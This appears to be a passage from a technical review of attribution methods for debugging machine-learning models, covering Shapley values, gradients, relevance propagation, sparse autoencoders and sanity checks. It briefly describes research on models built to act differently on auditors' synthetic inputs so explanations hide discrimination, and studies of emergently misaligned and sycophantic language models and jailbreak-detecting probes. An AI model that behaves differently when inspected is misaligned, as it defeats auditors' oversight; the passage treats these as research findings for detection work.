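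Filling in features independently is usually the better method for finding a shortcut. For example, the ship collection from the first section can be described by two features, "has the watermark" and "shows a ship". A model that outputs 1 whenever it detects the watermark has an average output of 0.45. For a watermarked ship, filling in independently attributes the whole 0.55 rise above that average to the watermark. Conditioning attributes 0.325 to the watermark and 0.225 to the ship, because 90% of the ship photographs carry the mark. The model has learned nothing about ships, but an investigator who saw those numbers could easily conclude that it had learned a fair amount about them.

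Conditioning helps when the suspect feature isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit when missing features were filled in independently, but it did get credit under conditioning, because it is correlated with features the model uses. The same calculation could reveal that a lender's model depends on a protected characteristic through other features, though simpler correlation checks might also find this.

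Their two main experiments illustrate the distinction but are weak tests of it. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants replace their highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. But for a linear model, that method's score for a feature is exactly the change in output from setting the feature to its average, so this result was almost guaranteed. In the second experiment, they used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes, but independent filling gave a similar benefit when they trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the calculations for conditioning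 took six hours.

A third option uses knowledge of what causes what. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), setting a feature's value also changes the features it causes. If $x_1$ causes its copy $x_2$, $x_1$ gets all the credit, whereas they share it equally if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. But investigators often don't know the causal structure, and a wrong guess changes the scores.

### Objections to both choices

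*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that each way of handling absent features has a serious fault.

With conditioning, the scores depend on which features are listed. Suppose the loan data contains a third feature, C, that is an exact copy of B, and the model's outputs stay the same. At least one of B and C now comes before A in two thirds of the orders instead of half, so A's share rises from 30 to 33.3. B and C get 8.3 each, or 16.7 together, where B alone got 20. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors could report different figures for the same model, depending on whether they included C. Filling in independently avoids this problem if the model ignores C, because an unused feature then scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

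But filling in features independently of one another produces unnatural inputs, as LIME also does. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third with a random value breaks that rule, yet the average still includes the model's outputs on these impossible inputs.

A model's owner can exploit this to hide discrimination. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the unnatural ones that KernelSHAP generates. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting explanations make the model look fair. LIME has the same weakness. This matters most when an outside auditor examines a model whose owner wants it to pass. Engineers debugging their own models have less reason to worry about deception, but unfamiliar inputs can still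 distort the explanations they get.

Chen and colleagues reply that neither choice is a fatal flaw, since each suits a different purpose. This is a good answer to the complaint that there are two definitions, but the problem of impossible inputs remains. They acknowledge that attribution currently works best when the features are independent.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people can use the scores correctly. Suppose a model's output is $2-(x-1)^2$, and $x$ averages 0 with a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so for a person with $x = 1$, whose output is 2, the Shapley value of $x$ is +2. That person might reasonably try to raise $x$ further, but the output is already at its maximum. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use, and another that found no evidence that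 SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They allow that Shapley values might help guide an investigation, and this more modest role is probably the right one in debugging.

### Irrelevant features that receive credit

Huang and Marques-Silva have a more basic objection, which applies even when the features are independent. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the prediction. Such a set resembles an anchor with a precision of 100%, except that the guarantee covers every possible input. They found cases where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

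*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row. As long as $x_1$ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. Yet the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Learning $x_1$ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning $x_2$ first raises it to 1.25, and learning $x_1$ afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25 that cancels the gain when the two orders are averaged.

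*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that this also happens in two published decision trees, one of them for diagnosing meningitis. In 19.7% of possible inputs for the meningitis tree and 16.8% for the other, some irrelevant feature had a larger score, in absolute value, than some relevant one. For five classifiers built from public datasets, the figure ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. The tree figures count every combination of feature values equally, even those few real patients would have, so the rate in actual use could be higher or lower.

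One defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns what would guarantee the output, whereas a Shapley value concerns why the output differs from the average. The 2023 paper rejects this defence, arguing that a score of zero for the only feature that can change the prediction will mislead people however the score is defined. Another response is to replace absent features with fixed reference values, but this made the problem more common in the critics' first experiments with true-or-false classifiers.

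Both sides have a point, because the score of 0 in the example is a correct average of two real effects but a bad guide to what would happen if someone changed $x_1$. *Null importance* (2026) observes more generally that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the choice of $v$. With independent filling, a feature that the model ignores always scores zero, but the model may still use a feature that scores zero, so a zero score isn't enough to rule a feature out. Changing the feature and running the model again is a better test. In the example, switching $x_1$ to 0 moves the output to 1.5, and switching $x_2$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

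The critics have since softened their position. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep Shapley values but redefine the scores. They set $v(S)$ to 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. This guarantee is hard to check for a complex model, so their software, nuSHAP, can check it against a sample of inputs instead.

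Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two, which seems too strong, because the average agreement was about 0 for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset about irises. Low agreement shows only that the methods measure different things. The study did not check either ranking against a known bug.

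### Choices for language models

A loan model has one output and a fixed list of features, whereas a language model returns a long text and its input can be divided into letters, tokens (words or word fragments), phrases or whole documents. Anyone calculating Shapley values for a language model must first choose a number to explain and a unit of input to switch on and off, and then find a way to make the calculation feasible.

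In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) keep all three choices simple. They use FinBERT, a language model that rates financial text as positive, neutral or negative, and turn its probabilities into a score between −1 and 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for this quarter scores 0.94, and the comparison text, which mentions a financial statement for this year, scores −0.04. They treat three phrases as features and replace absent phrases with the matching part of the comparison text. "Strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

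A sentence split into three phrases has only eight versions to run. Ten paragraphs would need 1,024 versions, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need far more than any computer could run, so using larger units greatly reduces the computation. But larger units also hide detail, because a paragraph's high score doesn't show whether a single misleading word caused it. A sensible compromise is to start with large units and divide only those with high scores, although this could miss an effect that depends on words in two different paragraphs.

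Chen and Guo also describe a way to explain why a model chose one label over another. Because Shapley values are additive, subtracting a feature's score for one label's probability from its score for the other's gives that feature's contribution to the difference. This is useful in debugging, which often involves finding out why the model preferred a particular wrong answer to the right one.

For free text, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain the probability of the whole response. They hold the response $r$ fixed and compare its probability given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when one token, $p_\mu$, is unknown:

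$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } p_\mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The calculation fills in an unknown token instead of deleting it. It averages over every token in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one in that position, given the rest of the prompt. This is a form of conditioning, so it largely avoids unnatural text. It requires the model's token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model running on one's own computer but often not from a commercial chatbot. It also takes a lot of computation, because in principle each prompt token requires a separate calculation for every entry in the vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries.

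The method removes one token at a time and keeps all the others, so its scores aren't Shapley values. If a prompt states the same false fact twice, removing either statement may barely change the response's probability, and both could score close to zero. Shapley values would also include the cases where the other statement is already missing, so they would divide the credit between the two, but they would require many more runs.

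## Tracing an output back through the network: gradients, relevance and internal features

LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they must run it repeatedly on altered inputs. With white-box access, an investigator can instead work backwards from one output through the network's layers, often in a single pass. The calculation can continue back to the input pixels or words, or stop partway and score features inside the network.

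### The gradient as an attribution

The gradient of an output with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, so standard software can also compute gradients with respect to every pixel of a photograph at once. A gradient map, or saliency map, shows the size of each pixel's gradient as brightness. In a linear model, each gradient equals the feature's coefficient, and people commonly debug such models by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value applies the same method to deep networks.

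The method fails when a network saturates, meaning that its output has levelled off. Let ReLU(a) be the larger of a and 0, a very common operation in neural networks, and take a network with one input:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)\big)$$

Suppose the output equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused the increase. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0.

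*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses almost the same function and reports that this flaw makes gradients highlight irrelevant features in practice. In the ship model from the first section, a clear watermark might push the "ship" score to its ceiling. Making the watermark slightly fainter would then not change the score, so the gradient map could be dark in the watermark's corner even though the score depends on the watermark.

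### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to add up gradients along the whole route from the baseline to the input. For feature $i$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the integrated gradient is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. With a black baseline, a photograph fades in from darkness. In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. This always works out, a property called completeness:

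$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, which is far cheaper than estimating Shapley values for thousands of pixels.

Completeness resembles SHAP's local accuracy, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the entire route. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". For debugging, integrated gradients shows which input currently limits the output, while Shapley values better show that both inputs are necessary.

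The researchers who introduced integrated gradients chose the method by axioms because they couldn't find a reliable test. When an attribution looks strange, the model may be relying on something strange or the attribution method may be at fault, and no experiment they considered could tell these apart. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proves four replacements, each using a different set of axioms.

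None of these proofs shows which baseline to use, and a bad one can hide a bug completely. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. If the ship agency's watermark were black and the baseline were the usual black image, the watermark's pixels would score zero however much the model relied on them. Running the method again with a white or blurred baseline is an easy precaution.

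### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output score itself back through the network. Each neuron divides its score, or relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, the rule is

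$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a neuron with a relevance of 1 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they sum to only 0.1, and dividing by this sum gives scores of 30 and −29, so practical versions modify the rule. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious problem for describing a model's behaviour, but less so for learning how a particular network produces it.

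Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues released in 2016, stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer consists of many coarse grids, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to every cell, averages the gradients within each grid, and uses that average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. The map depends on the label, so the same picture can have one map for "horse" and another for "rider". But a typical grid has only 7 cells on each side, so a small watermark would appear as a warm patch in the corner, with no indication of which object in that patch was responsible. (Sanity checks of such maps, a subject of the next section, found that some barely change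 when researchers scramble the network's weights.)

### Clustering many maps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag by inspecting heatmaps by hand, though few people will look through thousands of them. They computed LRP maps for horse pictures and saw that most of the relevance for the older of their two classifiers was in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Nobody had noticed before then that the tags appeared mainly on horses.

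Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts the maps automatically:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and group them by spectral clustering, which looks for sets of maps with strong links inside the set and weak links outside it.
4. Check for an eigengap, a jump in a series of numbers from the clustering that indicates well-separated groups.
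5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what each one means.

The older classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. One centred on a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. All the pictures show horses, so a list of correct predictions would not have separated the groups.

SpRAy was more useful on the deep network, where it found something people had missed. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network relied on padding in aeroplane pictures. SpRAy's clustering showed a large eigengap for "aeroplane", and one of the clusters had its relevance along the image borders. An experiment with a different padding method then confirmed that the network was relying on the padding.

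For a cleaner demonstration with a known answer, Delzer and Bender coloured half the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and left all the other digits white. The maps for zeros split into two clusters, one for pictures the model classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering in two dimensions for people to explore.

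SpRAy compares maps by where the relevance falls, which is probably why one tag produced two clusters. A watermark that appeared in a different place in every photograph might not form a cluster. The method also depends on differences among the maps within a class. If a model used the same shortcut on every picture in the class, the maps would form one large group with no eigengap to flag the shortcut, though a person who looked at a few of them might still notice it.

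### Why a wrong token beat a right one

A language model's probabilities for the next token start as raw scores called logits. An investigator can trace any logit back to the prompt, but, as with Shapley values for two competing labels, the difference between two scores is often more useful to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain the gap between the wrong token that the model wrote and a right one that it could have written:

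$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the grammar of the sentence so far, cancels out. The researchers use a version of LRP adapted to language models to divide $\Delta\ell$ among the tokens of the prompt. Tokens with positive scores favoured the mistake, and those with negative scores favoured the correction.

One prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and banned commas. The smallest model in the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion weights, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in this model, but it clearly did in a version with 4 billion weights. A plain gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which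 would have misled an investigator.

The study covered failures on four public benchmarks, but the method could use only a minority of those failures because it requires finding the first wrong token and a replacement that corrects the answer. The researchers had four language models suggest which token was wrong, checked the suggestions by hand, and required that the replacement lead to a correct answer.

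| Type of task | Failures collected | Share the method could use |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Acting as an agent with simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures on the instruction and agent tasks because they found no suitable replacement token. The results therefore describe failures with one clear error, which an agent that goes wrong gradually over a long task may not have.

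The scores on the prompt were enough to show a likely reason for most of the usable failures, except in mathematics. The most common pattern was that an important word in the prompt had too little influence. In one mathematics problem, the model had written $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and continued with a 0 instead of a 1. No word in the prompt explains that error. It presumably arose in the arithmetic, but the researchers' analysis was too coarse to find where.

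When the prompt scores didn't help, the researchers traced relevance through every layer. In one case, the task was to repeat a request and then answer it, starting with an opening bracket. After repeating the request, the model instead wrote "First", the next word in the prompt. The bracket's influence overtook that of "First" at layer 16 of 28, but later layers added enough in favour of "First" to reverse this. Tracing the layers locates the problem more precisely than a heatmap does, but it doesn't explain why the later layers favoured copying.

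To check the scores, Tan and colleagues hid the highest-ranked prompt tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the mistake. Across 60 failures, they had to hide an average of 1.7 tokens with their method and 3.7 with plain gradients. This is decent evidence that the ranking finds influential tokens, but the test did not require the model to produce the right token, and hiding words can leave unnatural text, as LIME's deletions do.

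Interpreting the heatmaps also takes judgement. Two annotators assessed whether and how the analysis explained each failure. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of the coding cases. All the models had at most 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the analysis works on the largest current models.

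### Sparse autoencoders and latent attribution

Pointing to words in the prompt doesn't always explain an output well. If a chatbot flatters its users whatever they ask, the cause is more likely to be a tendency inside the model than any particular word. But the network's internal activity is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activity.

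A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activity at one layer of the model. For an activity vector $a$, it produces a list of mostly zero activations $z_j$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$a \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, and each pair of $z_j$ and $d_j$ is a latent. A standard training goal minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, where $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most latents off at any moment. To name a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most. OpenAI's autoencoders typically have 2 million latents to name.

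OpenAI researchers had earlier used latents to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly in general. They compared each latent's activity before and after the harmful training, picked those that had changed most, and tested each one. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that a latent can change a great deal without causing the behaviour, and that the comparison requires a closely related model that behaves well, which may not exist.

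Their replacement needs only the faulty model. They run it repeatedly on the same prompt until they have a bad completion and a good one, and then estimate how much each latent favoured the bad one. The direct way to do this would be to set one latent's direction to its average level, recompute the probability of the completion, and repeat for all 2 million latents. To avoid that, they use a first-order estimate. Let $L$ be the loss on a completion, which rises as the completion becomes less probable, and let $g_t$ be its gradient with respect to the activity $a_t$ at prompt token $t$. With $\bar{a}$ as the average activity over many prompts, the estimated effect of latent $i$ is

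$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the loss responds to the latent's direction, and the second measures how far that direction is above its usual level. As an invented example, suppose a latent is 2 units above average, and the loss falls by 0.4 per unit for the bad completion and 0.1 per unit for the good one. The estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6 in favour of the bad completion. The method averages this difference over the tokens of each prompt and over many prompts, then ranks the latents by the result.

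This is again the gradient times the input, with the average activity as the baseline, and it has the same weakness. If the output has levelled off, a latent that was entirely responsible for it can score zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this and suggest integrated gradients or LRP as refinements, but use the simple version.

The researchers checked the ranking by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model writes. They studied two faulty models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. They suppressed each of the top 100 latents in a faulty model to see if its behaviour improved, and amplified each one in a separate, well-behaved model to see if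 its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the results.

In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour, in either direction, than the top 100 by change in activity. Their average effect was also larger. The comparison is fair because both lists went through the same test. The researchers expect attribution's advantage to grow when the harmful training is broader and changes many irrelevant latents, but they didn't test that.

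The same latent ranked first in both cases. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political writing. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% in one experiment and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. It may be a common cause, but amplifying a latent in a healthy model shows only that it can produce bad behaviour, and a strong push towards outrage would probably make almost any model's answers worse. Suppressing the latent in the faulty model is more informative because it tests whether the bad behaviour depends on it.

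### Attribution graphs

Latent attribution produces a ranked list of latents but doesn't show how they affect each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replace parts of the network with a transcoder of 30 million features, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what those parts compute. To build an attribution graph for a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, discard the weak links, and group similar features by hand.

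For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". There is also a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the path through "Texas" in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

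That intervention matters because the graph describes an imperfect imitation of the model, not the model itself. The imitation also takes the model's attention pattern (where it moves information between words) as given, so the graph might not explain a bug in that pattern. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes.

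Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use the same kind of transcoder to search image models for shortcuts without anyone having to guess them first. They look for features that strongly influence a label but are seldom active in pictures of the labelled object. In one network they found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also found. The method misses shortcuts that are common in pictures of the object. It would treat a watermark on 90% of the ship photographs as a legitimate sign of a ship, so it needs pictures from sources that don't share the bias. The researchers combined three datasets, which helps only if the datasets have different flaws.

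### What the latents miss

All these methods assume that the latents correspond to something the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for debugging, because a fault that survives ordinary testing may well involve something rare.

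They also trained autoencoders on real language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how easy the latents are to interpret, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. A latent with a plausible name and some effect on the output is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The result doesn't prove that normal latents are meaningless, because the restricted autoencoders still learned in their remaining parts.

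Latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a "refusal" feature found in chat data did not carry over to web text in the same model. The paper adds that steering with a latent can work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, and that several latents can appear to control the same behaviour. An investigator who finds a latent that fixes a problem should therefore test it on other kinds of prompts before calling it the cause.

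Several groups have measured how well latents work on shifted data, mostly by using them in probes. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as harmful intent, from a model's internal activity. If latents matched the model's concepts, a probe that used only a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns and should keep working on unfamiliar data.

The results have been poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared latent-based probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. On eight of the tasks, the researchers also changed the test data, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and logistic regression on the raw activity generally did better than the latent-based probes. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested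 them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, while probes built on about 20 latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team cut back its work on improving sparse autoencoders.

Other results are more mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests whether a model's activity can be used to tell if a question is answerable. The best autoencoder features, or latents, were about 0.8 accurate on familiar data, against 0.9 for linear probes. Their accuracy varied widely on other datasets, where a few matched the linear probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. In its small example, sparse coding,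 an older technique that works out the active features afresh for each input, succeeded where even an autoencoder trained with the right answers failed. This suggests that the idea of sparse features may be sound but that autoencoders may be a poor way to find them, though a toy example isn't enough to establish this.

Sam Marks, who worked on an earlier method for tracing circuits of latents, objects that these probing experiments test the wrong thing. He argues that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses few concepts isn't guaranteed to generalise well. He thinks a fairer test is to have a person read the latents and exclude those that shouldn't matter. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room", but one of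 its eight latents responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent in such probes improved their scores on shifted data by 0.024 on that task and 0.052 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Marks is right that autoencoders may still be useful for debugging even if they classify poorly. The DeepMind team used its autoencoder's latents to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in the training set differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed those differences before running its main comparison. The team thinks it could have found them without an autoencoder, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults with simpler probes. An investigator who already has a trained autoencoder should probably use it to look for possible faults, but training one for that purpose would be hard to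 justify before trying a linear probe.

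## Do attributions expose bugs? Controlled tests and proofs

Researchers found most of the faults described so far by investigating attributions that looked odd. These examples leave out the cases where a broken model had a normal-looking attribution or a sound model had an odd one. To count those cases, researchers have built models with known faults and checked whether attributions reveal them. Others have proved limits that apply to whole families of attribution methods.

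### Scrambling the weights

The simplest test compares a trained network's attribution maps with the maps it produces after its weights are replaced with random values, and needs no planted fault. Julius Adebayo and others ran this test on image networks in 2018 and called it a sanity check. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its maps look like the trained network's, the maps can't be showing what the trained network learned. They may only be picking out edges in the photograph.

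Adebayo and colleagues repeated the check in their 2020 paper on debugging. They reset the layers of VGG-16, a widely used image network, one after another, starting at the output end. This imitates the coding error in their list of bugs. Resetting the layers nearest the output barely changed the maps from several methods, including some variants of LRP and guided backpropagation, which follows gradients backwards but drops the negative ones.

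Sixt and colleagues proved mathematically in 2019 why this happens. To go back through a layer, these methods in effect multiply by a matrix of mostly positive numbers. The product of many such matrices approaches one that turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in overall brightness. By the time the calculation reaches the pixels, it has lost almost everything the upper layers contributed.

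The check takes little effort, so it is worth running before using heatmaps to debug a model. Passing it isn't strong evidence that a method's maps are meaningful, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also give a different map for every set of weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to methods that examine a network's internals. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions and did not correct for those that would pass by chance.

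The researchers tested a copy of the language network BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about film reviews. They fed it 300 sentences from reviews and looked for components of its activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as expected, because about ten in every 200 components will pass by luck. A standard correction for multiple tests solves that problem. But a probe trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and the probe can learn for itself how those words relate to sentiment. The probe's success therefore shows only that the information is available, which doesn't mean the network uses it.

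The paper cites similar findings for sparse autoencoders and for circuits, the small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. It proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the trained network does better. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, since the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all by luck. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made others look much smaller.

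Randomised copies don't help choose between explanations that fit a trained network equally well. Networks often have backup routes, so when an investigator switches off the component responsible for a fault, other components may take over and nothing changes. The investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the component had nothing to do with the fault.

### Four planted bugs

The 2020 paper compared 15 attribution methods on four bugs, including the weight reset. To create another of the bugs, a spurious correlation, the researchers placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they gave the network backgrounds with no animals, it told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the shortcut.

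They measured whether the maps highlighted the background with structural similarity, a score of how alike two pictures look. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, but the comparison was lenient. The reference picture was based on the method's own map of the empty background, so a high score mainly indicates that adding an animal changed the map little. A stricter reference gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. Against that reference, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1, including VarGrad, which had the highest score on the lenient comparison. Most of the methods probably did detect the background, but less cleanly than the lenient scores suggest.

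The methods did worse at exposing wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared two maps of the same training picture, one from a network trained on the correct label and one from a network trained on the wrong label. The two maps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so nobody could pick out the mislabelled pictures by looking at the maps. This makes sense because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and a network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still be using the pixels that show the bird.

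For the fourth bug, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. The maps often resembled those from a network trained on clothing. With plain gradients, the digit network's maps had a similarity of 0.70 to the clothing network's maps, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed that the rankings were almost unrelated.

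Some of these failures matter less than others. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that a network with reset weights gives wrong answers, so accuracy monitoring would catch it. Explanations are most needed when a model relies on a shortcut and gives right answers for a bad reason, and the attributions also did best in those cases.

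People used the maps less than this might suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells software that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture.

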